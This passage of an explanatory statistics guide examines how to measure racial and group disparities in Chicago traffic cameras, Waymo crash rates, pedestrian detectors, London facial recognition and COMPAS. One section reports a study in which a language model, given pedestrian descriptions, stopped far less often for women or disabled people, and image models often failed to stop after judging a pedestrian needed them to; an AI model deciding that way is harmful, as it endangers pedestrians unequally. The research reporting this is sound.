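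The amount of driving affects ticket rates. In 2020 the ticket rate in majority-Black ZIP codes rose to more than three times the rate in majority-white ones, even though the city didn't lower its threshold for speeding tickets until the following March. ProPublica attributes the rise to the pandemic, because Black and Hispanic workers were far less likely to have jobs they could do from home.

Road design also affects how many tickets a camera generates. ProPublica compared two speed cameras on streets with the same 30 mph limit. One is on West 127th Street, which has four lanes and runs past a steel plant in a majority-Black neighbourhood. The other is on West Montrose Avenue, a two-lane street beside a park in a whiter and richer area. In 2020 the city sent out 22,389 tickets from the first camera for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, and five from the second. The city had spread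 its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Hispanic and white neighbourhoods, so an analyst who counted cameras would have found no disparity.

### Tickets per driver on the road

Many people drive through a neighbourhood without living there, so its residents poorly represent the drivers who pass its cameras. Xu and colleagues used data from Replica, a company that simulates a population of travellers from phone location signals. The data cover about 46 million trips in the Chicago area on a typical day in 2020, before the pandemic. The researchers estimated the racial mix of drivers on each road from the census areas where the drivers lived.

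They then compared that mix with more than 700,000 camera tickets and nearly 650,000 police stops from 2019. The University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024) gives the results for evenly split roads.

| Where half the drivers are | Their share of camera tickets | Their share of police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 54% | 70% |
| White | Just under 50% | Under 20% |

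Because half the drivers are Black, these shares convert to rate ratios. Black drivers received camera tickets at about 1.2 times (54/46) the rate of other drivers on the same road, and police stopped them at 2.3 times (70/30) the rate of other drivers.

Speed cameras record speeding whoever is driving, so Xu and colleagues can use them to test whether police stop Black drivers more often because those drivers break more traffic rules. If speeding is a good proxy for other offences, the camera ratio of 1.2 implies that police stopped Black drivers about twice as often as their driving would predict (2.3 ÷ 1.2). But *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024), an article by one of Xu's co-authors, reports that more than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned licence plates, registration or equipment, which speed cameras don't check.

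Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, also used phone data, in a study of police stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. To estimate who was present in each precinct, they averaged the racial mix of the precincts people came from, weighted by the time those people spent in the precinct being measured. Suppose a precinct's residents are 10% Black, but visitors from a precinct that is 60% Black account for 40% of the time people spend in it. The people present are then 30% Black (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60%). If 30% of the people police stop there are Black, that is three times Black people's share of residents but equal to their share of the people present. The phone data greatly altered the study's estimates, though it still found a large amount of racial bias.

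A road-by-road comparison can't show whether police or cameras are in the right places. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* found that in each of ten American cities, areas with 10% of residents accounted for 56% to 76% of speeding stops. A police force could treat everyone on the same road alike and still stop one group far more often across the city.

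### Why the gap shrinks but does not vanish

The household rate is a product of three parts:

tickets per household = camera passes per household × tickets per pass for the average driver at those cameras × the household's rate relative to that average driver

Xu and colleagues compared drivers on the same road, so their ratio of 1.2 measures only the gap in the last part. If the ratio per household is 2, the other parts together contribute a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). By this rough estimate, most of the gap between households comes from how often people drive past cameras and which roads those cameras are on.

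Nobody has explained the remaining gap. Tilahun, another co-author, suggests in the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* that it may reflect a factor the researchers didn't examine, such as drivers' age.

The true gap for cameras could also be larger than 54% suggests. For police stops, the researchers took the driver's race from the police report. For camera tickets, they inferred it from the census tract to which the city mailed the ticket, so they couldn't detect a difference between Black and white drivers from the same tract. Suppose half of a road's drivers come from a tract that is 90% Black and half from one that is 10% Black. If Black drivers actually received 56% of the tickets, this method would show 54%. The error grows as tracts become more mixed. If the tracts were 72% and 28% Black, the method would show 54%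 even if the true share were 70%, as high as for police stops. Much of Chicago is more segregated than that, so the method probably explains only a small part of the difference between cameras and police.

The split of the household gap is only an illustration, because the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

| | ProPublica | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Red-light and speed | Speed |
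| Years | Tickets from 2015 to 2019 | Tickets from 2019, traffic from one day in 2020 |
| Race | The majority in the ZIP code where the vehicle is registered | The mix in the census tract where the city mailed the ticket |
| Denominator | Households | Drivers on the same road |

Both studies also assign a ticket to the vehicle's owner, who may not have been driving.

### What each camera figure is good for

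Levinson calls the cameras "equal opportunity ticketers". That is a fair description of how they treat two drivers on the same road, which is the relevant fact for a council deciding whether cameras should replace police stops. But it describes little of the camera programme as a whole, because the council also chose which roads to monitor and how much to charge. For those decisions, it needs to know what each neighbourhood receives and pays.

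In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a report for the city, Sutton and Tilahun (2022) calculated tickets both per household and per vehicle. Per household, majority-Black census tracts received the most tickets, followed by majority-Hispanic tracts. But speed cameras in majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods issued fewer tickets per vehicle than those elsewhere. In majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods, 71% of speed cameras are in school zones, compared with 41% across the city, and school cameras operate for fewer hours than those near parks. The extra tickets for Hispanic households therefore probably come from red-light cameras, from speed cameras in other neighbourhoods or from more driving.

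Even the number of tickets per household understates the difference in burden. A $100 ticket can grow to $244 with late penalties. Low-income residents incurred late fees on 46% of their tickets, compared with 17% for upper-income residents. If every late ticket grew to the full $244, the average $100 ticket would cost a low-income resident $166 and an upper-income resident $124. If a low-income household also got twice as many tickets as an upper-income household and had half the income, and both paid in full, tickets would take about 5.4 times as large a share of the low-income household's income (2 × 1.34 × 2).

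Sutton and Tilahun measured the burden of fines and fees as a share of residents' income. It averaged about 0.37% across census tracts, with a maximum of 1.49%. The burden fell disproportionately on low-income Black and Hispanic residents.

| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Do Black drivers get more tickets than others on the same road? | Share of tickets against share of drivers |
| Which neighbourhoods receive the most tickets? | Tickets per household |
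| Which cameras catch the most drivers for the traffic they see? | Tickets per vehicle |
| Who loses the most to fines? | Fines and fees as a share of income |

Sutton and Tilahun estimate that 101 speed cameras also prevented 36 fatal and severe-injury crashes over three years, a 15% reduction. Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, according to a city report that ProPublica cites, so they may gain more from an effective camera. But Sutton and Tilahun found little relationship between the number of tickets from a camera and its effect on safety, so the neighbourhoods that pay the most in fines don't necessarily get the most protection.

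### Self-driving cars per million miles

Exposure data for self-driving cars are unusually good, but they describe the cars and not the people around them. The latest figures from the driverless taxi company Waymo, announced in September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June. Waymo compares its crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

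| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 0.03 | 0.34 | −93% |

The pedestrian rates are based on 7 crashes involving Waymo's cars and an expected 93 involving human drivers. All the rates include crashes that were someone else's fault.

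Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because two human drivers who collide produce one crash but both drivers' miles are in the denominator, while Waymo's miles include only its own car. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo with the first figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

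Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, much as an analyst might standardise for day and night driving. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 3. If a self-driving fleet does three quarters of its driving downtown, the human benchmark for that mix of driving is 5 (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2). A fleet with a rate of 4 would crash more often than the citywide human average, but less often than human drivers with the same mix of downtown and suburban driving.

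The human benchmark for injury crashes varies widely by city. It is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. If Waymo compared its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers, the reduction would appear to be 66% instead of 90%.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates drivers never report to the police. Without that correction the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because human mileage data are yearly averages. It also has no public data for comparing its cars with human taxi drivers.

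Waymo publishes the crash figures for its own cars, but others can check them. It takes its crashes from reports that NHTSA requires, a better source than the news-based incident databases that barely tracked California's crash records. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, describes the method and applies it to 56.7 million miles. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

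### Why miles cannot show a gap between groups

None of these rates shows whether the cars are equally safe for every group of pedestrians. Splitting the injuries by group wouldn't be enough, because pedestrians are bystanders and the miles a car drives don't measure any particular group's exposure to it.

Suppose driverless cars travel 10 million miles in a city and injure 4 child pedestrians and 12 adult pedestrians. They pass children 1 million times and adults 9 million times. The area they serve has 100,000 children and 400,000 adults.

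| Injuries per | Children | Adults | Rate ratio, children to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million vehicle-miles | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1/3 |
| Million encounters | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 100,000 residents | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |

Dividing both injury counts by the same 10 million miles leaves their ratio at 4 to 12. Children look safer only because the cars meet fewer of them. Per encounter, a child is three times as likely as an adult to be injured. The gap is narrower per resident, because the average child meets the cars less often than the average adult.

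Counting encounters requires defining one, for example as a car passing within 20 metres of someone who is in the road or about to step into it. The cars' sensors could supply the count, but someone would have to guess each pedestrian's group from the images. The count would also depend on how well the cars detect people. If the software missed a larger share of children than of adults, the company would undercount encounters with children, and children's injury rate per encounter would come out too high.

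Residents are easier to count. Waymo publishes its mileage for small map cells and the ZIP code of most of its crashes (some 2025 reports lack ZIP codes because NHTSA temporarily dropped them from the form). An analyst could combine these with census data to compare miles and crashes per resident in majority-Black and majority-white areas. Like ProPublica's comparison, this one would be weakened because the people walking in an area may not live there. Phone location data could help estimate who is present, as in Chicago, if the analyst could tell walkers from drivers.

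Even with perfect exposure data, seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few to compare groups. If two groups had equal numbers of encounters and four of the seven crashes involved one group, the rate ratio would be 1.3, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.3 to 6. A useful comparison may require many more miles of driving.

An analyst would also need to know how large the gap between groups already is with human drivers. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited about 30% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. A fleet of driverless cars could therefore narrow a gap between groups without closing it.

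### How often software misses a pedestrian

Since injuries are so rare, researchers have tested the software that finds pedestrians in camera images. They measure the miss rate, the share of pedestrians the software fails to detect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images, after labelling the people in them by sex and age. For skin tone, they used existing labels for images from the United States. The table gives the results for three of the detectors and the average of all eight.

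| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Light-skinned missed | Dark-skinned missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. On average they missed children 1.8 times as often, a gap of 20.14 percentage points that Li and colleagues describe as a 20.14% higher miss rate. The ratio was largest for the most accurate detectors. Cascade RCNN missed children about five times as often as adults, while CSP missed them 1.3 times as often because it also missed many adults.

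Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. The gap persisted at night, when the average miss rates were 63% for children and 38% for adults, although the night images included only about 70 children.

The averages for skin tone are nearly equal, but individual detectors differ in opposite directions. All four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people more often, and the difference was statistically significant for three. Three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, but none of these differences was significant. Li and colleagues' conclusion that there is little overall bias is right for the average, but a carmaker would install a single detector, whose bias may differ from the average.

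The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which detection was less precise for darker-skinned pedestrians in low light. In Li and colleagues' night images, the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that detection differs by age is much more consistent.

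Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities, sorted by posture instead of age or skin tone. The detectors tended to miss people whose legs were close together, whose elbows were straight or who were side-on to the camera. Missing side-on pedestrians is a particular concern because people crossing the road are typically side-on. A comparison between groups could therefore partly reflect what people were doing when the camera recorded them.

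After driving software detects a pedestrian, it still has to decide whether to stop. Some researchers want to use general-purpose AI models to make driving decisions, so Yoldas and colleagues gave four language models written descriptions of 3,157 scenes in which someone was about to cross, changing only the description of the pedestrian. Three of the models nearly always stopped. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped 92% of the time when the description didn't mention gender, 61% of the time for women and 10% for people described as paralysed. Its decisions also differed significantly by age and skin tone.

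The design resembles a rate per encounter in which every encounter is identical, so it isolates the effect of the description well. But a car's camera doesn't produce a written description of a pedestrian's disability. Yoldas and colleagues also tested models that interpret images directly, and these often did not stop even after judging that the pedestrian needed them to. Typical stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30% across models. Since the models also guessed each pedestrian's group, the researchers could show only that decisions varied with those guesses. Most of the models were small enough to run on board a car, and the results don't describe how any company's driverless cars behave.

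### From a miss rate to a harm rate

A miss rate contains no injuries and no real encounters. Decomposition shows what is missing:

injuries per encounter = chance that the car needs to react × chance that it fails to detect the person in time × chance that the failure leads to a collision × injuries per collision

Detector tests only help show whether a car detects a person in time, and a single image is a poor measure of even that, because a car takes many images as it approaches. Suppose a car fails to react only if it misses someone in five images in a row. If each miss were independent, Li and colleagues' average miss rates would give a 1.6% chance (0.439⁵) of failing to react to a child and a 0.08% chance for an adult, a ratio of about 22 instead of 1.8. If the software missed the same people in every image, for example because they were partly hidden, the ratio would stay at 1.8. Real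 misses probably fall between these extremes, so the gap in single images doesn't determine the gap in injuries.

The miss rate also depends on how confident the software must be before it reports a person. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' test, the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians at the lowest confidence setting and 61% at the highest. At a lower setting, a detector finds more people but also produces more false detections, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. A miss rate measured at one setting may not apply to a car that uses another.

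Cars may also carry sensors other than cameras, and the detectors in these tests are research models. If Waymo's cars missed a quarter of adult pedestrians, as the average detector did in single images, they would be very unlikely to have 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. But that low total doesn't rule out a gap between children and adults.

To turn a miss rate into a harm rate, an operator would need to test the complete system it puts on the road, at the distances where braking can still prevent a collision. It would then need to know how many times a pedestrian from each group was in the car's path, and what share of late detections ended in a collision. The last part of the formula depends on the pedestrian's body as well as on the car. The Spanish pedestrian data showed that older people are more likely to die when a vehicle hits them, so equal detection at every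 age would still not produce equal harm.

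## Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

The dispute over police facial recognition is about false alerts, in which the software identifies someone as the wrong person. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and got ten false alerts, eight of them about Black people. The force said the imbalance was "not statistically significant", while a campaigner called it "disturbing". To judge between them, we need to know how many of the scanned faces were Black, but the force doesn't keep the data that would show this.

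*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court ruling on the force's facial recognition policy, describes how the system works. Cameras capture faces in a public place, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score reaches a preset threshold, the system alerts officers, who compare the two images and decide what to do.

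### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, a press release about its 2025 annual report, puts the false alert rate at 0.0003%. That is 10 false alerts divided by 3,147,436 faces. The news article *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* divides the same 10 by the 2,077 alerts and gets 0.48%. The two rates are linked:

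false alerts per face = alerts per face × false alerts per alert

About one face in 1,500 set off an alert, and about one alert in 208 was false.

The 2025 report is the only annual report that the Metropolitan Police list on their website, but the force also publishes a log of each deployment. The entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which run from 6 January to 16 October, add up to roughly 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. The log's "false alert rate" is per face. At Wood Green on 18 March, 2 of the 22 alerts were false, and the log gives the rate as 0.006%. (At Uxbridge on 1 October it gives 0.00008% for one false alert among 12,308 faces, which should be 0.008%.)

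The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that a force could scan 100,000 people, flag 17 of them, all wrongly, and still report an error rate of 0.017%. Its *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) describes a similar later case, in which the British Transport Police, who cover the railways, scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false.

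| Operation | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Per face | Per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 4.6 million | 2,900 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Wood Green, 18 March 2026 | 31,360 | 22 | 2 | 0.006% | 9% |
| British Transport Police, by June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

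The railway police had the same error rate per face as the Metropolitan Police, although their only alert was wrong. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that they eventually scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from facial recognition. The extra scans lowered the error rate per face without finding anyone.

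The false-positive rate per face scanned measures a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged, while the rate per alert helps an officer decide how far to trust an alert. Either rate can be zero by chance when there are few alerts. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts with no false positives. At London's rate of 0.48% per alert, 61 alerts would include no false positives about three times in four, so Sussex's record doesn't show that its system is better than London's.

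Both rates also leave out people whom the system identified correctly but the police then let go. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the system, counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 without taking further action. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 12 false alerts for the same year. Presumably, some of the 925 were on a watchlist because of a court order, and officers found that they were complying with it. Counting every fruitless stop as a harm would make the numerator about 77 times as large as counting only false alerts.

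### Whether eight out of ten could be chance

Suppose that ethnicity makes no difference to a person's risk of a false alert when they walk past a camera. Each false alert then has a probability of being about a Black person equal to the Black share of the faces scanned, which we can call s. The chance that eight or more out of ten are Black is:

45 × s⁸ × (1 − s)² + 10 × s⁹ × (1 − s) + s¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten, and 45 and 10 are the numbers of ways to pick eight and nine alerts, respectively, out of ten. The table shows how much the answer depends on s. Its last column divides the number of false alerts per face for Black people by the number for everyone else. If s is 40%, for example, the ratio is (8 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.6), or 6.

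| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten | Rate ratio, Black people to others |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 0.0004% | 26 |
| 30% | 0.16% | 9 |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 |
| 60% | 17% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 68% | 1 |

The first row uses the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census. This share is a poor guide to who walks past the cameras, but it can be used to compare false alerts per resident. Assuming that the ten people were Londoners, Black residents had about 26 times as many false alerts per head as other residents. This ratio is valid regardless of where the police put the cameras.

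For the rate per face, the imbalance would be significant in a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level if Black people made up less than about 44% of those scanned. In a one-sided test for an excess of Black people, the threshold would be about 49%.

The force hasn't made clear which test it used. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes a passage of the force's report in which it says that the finding was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were not significant, but the passage doesn't name a test or a comparison group. The force can't have compared the false alerts with a record of who walked past, because Holgate and Farbey explain that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match and blurs their face in the images that officers see. Even the number of faces in the deployment log is an estimate. The force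 must therefore have assumed what share of the faces were Black, or tested the ten false alerts against something else, such as the people who set off alerts.

An estimated disparity can be large without being statistically significant. If half the scanned faces were Black, Black people would have an estimated four times the risk of a false alert per scan, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 39 times.

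The force could get a better answer, without keeping anybody's data, if observers at a sample of deployments recorded the apparent ethnicity of every hundredth passer-by. A thousand observations spread over many sites would estimate the share to within a few percentage points. Even a rough figure would be enough, since this test only has to show whether the share is well below 44%. The observers would need to judge ethnicity the same way as whoever classified the ten false alerts.

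The force could also publish the ethnicity of the 17 people who triggered false alerts in its 2026 log, which doesn't record it. If about four fifths of them were Black, as in the earlier year, the combined total would be roughly 22 out of 27. The imbalance would be statistically significant unless more than about 62% of the scanned faces were Black.

#### Who is on the watchlist

The chance of a false alert also depends on the faces that the software compares a passer-by with. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, because the system had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey write that the officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. (This was before the period that the annual report covers. The force says that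 officers didn't stop four of the ten people in its report and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.)

Relatives are an extreme case, but people of the same ethnicity and sex are also easier to confuse. In National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested different software, most false matches were with people of the same group as the person in the photograph. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more chances to be mistaken for someone on it, even if the software is equally accurate for every pair of faces. In South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, a researcher at Big Brother Watch said the watchlist disproportionately targets ethnic minorities. The Metropolitan Police responded to a freedom of information request for the ethnic make-up of ten recent watchlists by saying it didn't hold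 the information, because it deletes each list within 24 hours of the deployment.

The test therefore lacks two denominators, the number of people scanned and the number of people on the watchlists. A passer-by's risk depends on both the software and the watchlist, and we could separate their effects if we knew the second denominator.

#### What the laboratory test of the live system can settle

The force also relies on laboratory evidence, saying that independent testing by the National Physical Laboratory found its live system accurate and balanced for ethnicity and gender at the thresholds it uses (at least 0.6 and typically 0.64). OECD's *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns* (2025) lists a news report in which an expert rejected the force's claim that the study supports bias-free use.

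The size of the test alone gives reason to doubt that it could detect differences in error rates between groups. The laboratory's images for the live system, collected in 2022, came from 401 volunteers, while on London's streets the system makes about one false alert per 315,000 faces. A test on a few hundred people can show that errors are rare at a threshold of 0.64, but it would probably find none in any group, even if one group's true rate were six times another's.

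The court case didn't resolve the question either. The claimants argued that the force's policy leaves officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras, and the judges, Holgate and Farbey, stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes their view that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". That describes how the claimants argued their case, and the court did not need to calculate a rate for any group.

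### Where the police put the cameras

The Black share of the scanned faces depends on where the cameras go. Most deployments are at crime hotspots, which the force's policy defines as areas about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 (63%) were in wards where the White share of residents was below the London average. The London Assembly reports that 92 of 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas with an above-average Black share of residents, and South West Londoner reports that almost half were in such wards in 2025.

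These counts need their own denominator. If about half of London's wards had an above-average Black share, placing half the deployments there would be proportionate. The proportion of such wards is probably lower, because London's Black population is concentrated in some parts of the city, which raises the average above the share in a typical ward. An analyst could use the number of hotspots as the denominator instead, but that would treat police judgments about where crime is worst as neutral.

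Deployments also differ greatly in size. In 2026 the police scanned about 5,900 faces on one day in Harlesden and about 56,000 on another in Tottenham Court Road. Counting deployments gives these two equal weight, although the second exposed nearly ten times as many people. Garbett's figures per resident have a similar weakness. Since 2020, Westminster has had 36.72 deployments per 100,000 residents and Barnet 0.26, but many of the people who walk through Oxford Circus or Leicester Square live elsewhere, as do many drivers on a Chicago road.

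Despite these problems, the placement figures make a Black share of 44% look unlikely. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) lists three camera areas with high Black populations, where the shares are 40%, 36% and 34%. A critic chose these areas because their shares were high, so the share across all deployments should be lower, unless passers-by are very different from residents. If the force meant that the imbalance is not significant per face scanned, it was probably wrong.

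The 2026 log contains another hint that false alerts may be more common in areas with larger Black populations. The police scanned about 620,000 faces at five West End sites (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Leicester Square, Piccadilly Circus and Marble Arch) without a false alert. In Harlesden and Catford, which both have large Black populations, they scanned about 43,000 faces and had four false alerts. At the year's average rate, we would expect about two in the West End and 0.2 in Harlesden and Catford combined. The contrast is weaker than it looks because these places were picked after seeing where the false alerts happened. A better test would first match every deployment with the ethnic mix of its area, then check whether false alerts rise with the Black share.

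Places also differ in how many people on the watchlist walk past. In 2026 the cameras produced about 7 alerts per 10,000 faces in Brixton and 2.5 at Oxford Circus. According to South West Londoner, the force's annual report attributes demographic imbalances in alerts to where the cameras are deployed, and says that crime hotspots often overlap with deprived areas. This may well be true, but the people who live there are no less exposed. Garbett writes that people are often already in range by the time they see a sign warning them about the cameras, so the exposure is largely imposed on them.

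### A fair rate per alert and an unfair rate per face

The force's claim could be right if it tested the false alerts against all alerts. Suppose a quarter of the scanned faces were Black, but half of the 2,077 alerts were about Black people because more of them were on the watchlist.

| | Black people | Everyone else | Rate ratio | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts per million faces | 10.2 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.04% |
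| False alerts per 1,000 alerts | 7.7 | 1.9 | 4 | 5.5% |

The same ten errors would be strong evidence of a disparity when counted per face scanned, but would fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance when counted per alert. The force could say that its alerts were about equally reliable for both groups, within the limits of chance, while campaigners could say that an innocent Black person walking past the van was far more likely to be wrongly flagged.

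American researchers had much the same argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that scored how likely defendants were to commit another crime. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether police charged them with a new offence within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
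| Scored as higher risk but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| All who did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Errors as a share of those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| All who were scored as higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Errors as a share of those scored as higher risk | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold the COMPAS risk-scoring program, each correctly calculated a different rate from the same errors, which were defendants scored as higher risk who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided the errors by everyone who did not reoffend, and concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe divided them by everyone the program scored as higher risk, and replied that a high score meant about the same for Black and white defendants.

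The two rates diverged because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended on this measure, which depends on whom the police arrest. Researchers then proved mathematically that if reoffending is more common in one group, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders in each must wrongly label a larger share of non-reoffenders in the group with more reoffending.

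If false facial recognition alerts were the same share of alerts in every group, the group with more alerts per face scanned would also have more false alerts per face scanned. A more accurate system would reduce both kinds of error without closing the gap between the two rates. False alerts harm people who are not on any watchlist, so the rate per face better measures whether the cameras burden one group of innocent people more than another.

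### The test of the national database

British police also use retrospective facial recognition, which searches the Police National Database for the face of an unknown suspect, for instance from a photograph taken on a phone. It uses different software from London's live cameras. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software for the Home Office with photographs of the 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras from agencies and young police cadets. The test database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from the Asian, Black and white groups.

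The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer also had a photograph in the database, and 3,914 in which the volunteer did not. Any match in the second kind of search is false, and the false match rate is the percentage of those searches that return at least one match. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers, 5.5% for Black volunteers and 9.9% for Black women. The 5.5% means that when the police search for a Black person who isn't in the database, the software returns at least one candidate about one time in 18. It doesn't mean that the software misidentifies 5.5% of Black people, or that 5.5% of the matches it returns for Black suspects are wrong.

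The rates depend heavily on the threshold, the score that a pair of photographs must reach before the software returns a match.

| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, white | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
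| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the false match rates of Black and white volunteers falls from 39 percentage points to 5.5, while the ratio rises from about 4 to well over 100. The gap at 0.80 is much more reliable than the ratio, which is nearly meaningless because the white rate is no larger than its standard error, as would happen if all the white false matches came from one volunteer. With no threshold, the software always returns its best candidates, so every search for someone who isn't in the database returns false candidates, whatever the person's ethnicity.

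At 0.90 false matches disappear, but the software finds fewer of the people who are in the database, and a different disparity opens. It finds 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones. A victim whose attacker is Black would then be slightly less likely to get a match. (The 0.64 that the Metropolitan Police use for live recognition isn't a laxer setting than these, because thresholds for different software aren't comparable.)

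The laboratory's percentages are shares of searches, but a false match harms the person in the database whom the police may wrongly suspect. To estimate who would be harmed, the laboratory recalculated the results as if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people police arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women then made up 9% of the top-ranked false matches but about 1% of those arrested. White men made up 29% of these false matches and 69% of those arrested.

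The laboratory concludes that the mix of people whom the police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the software. Its figures support this, since Black women's share of the false matches was 37% when it gave every group equal weight. But in the recalculation, their share of the false matches is still about nine times their share of the searches. Whether a Black woman in the real database runs a higher risk than a white man also depends on how many people from each group the database holds. The test database held equal numbers from each group, which the real one almost certainly doesn't.

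In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the bias in 2024, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026.

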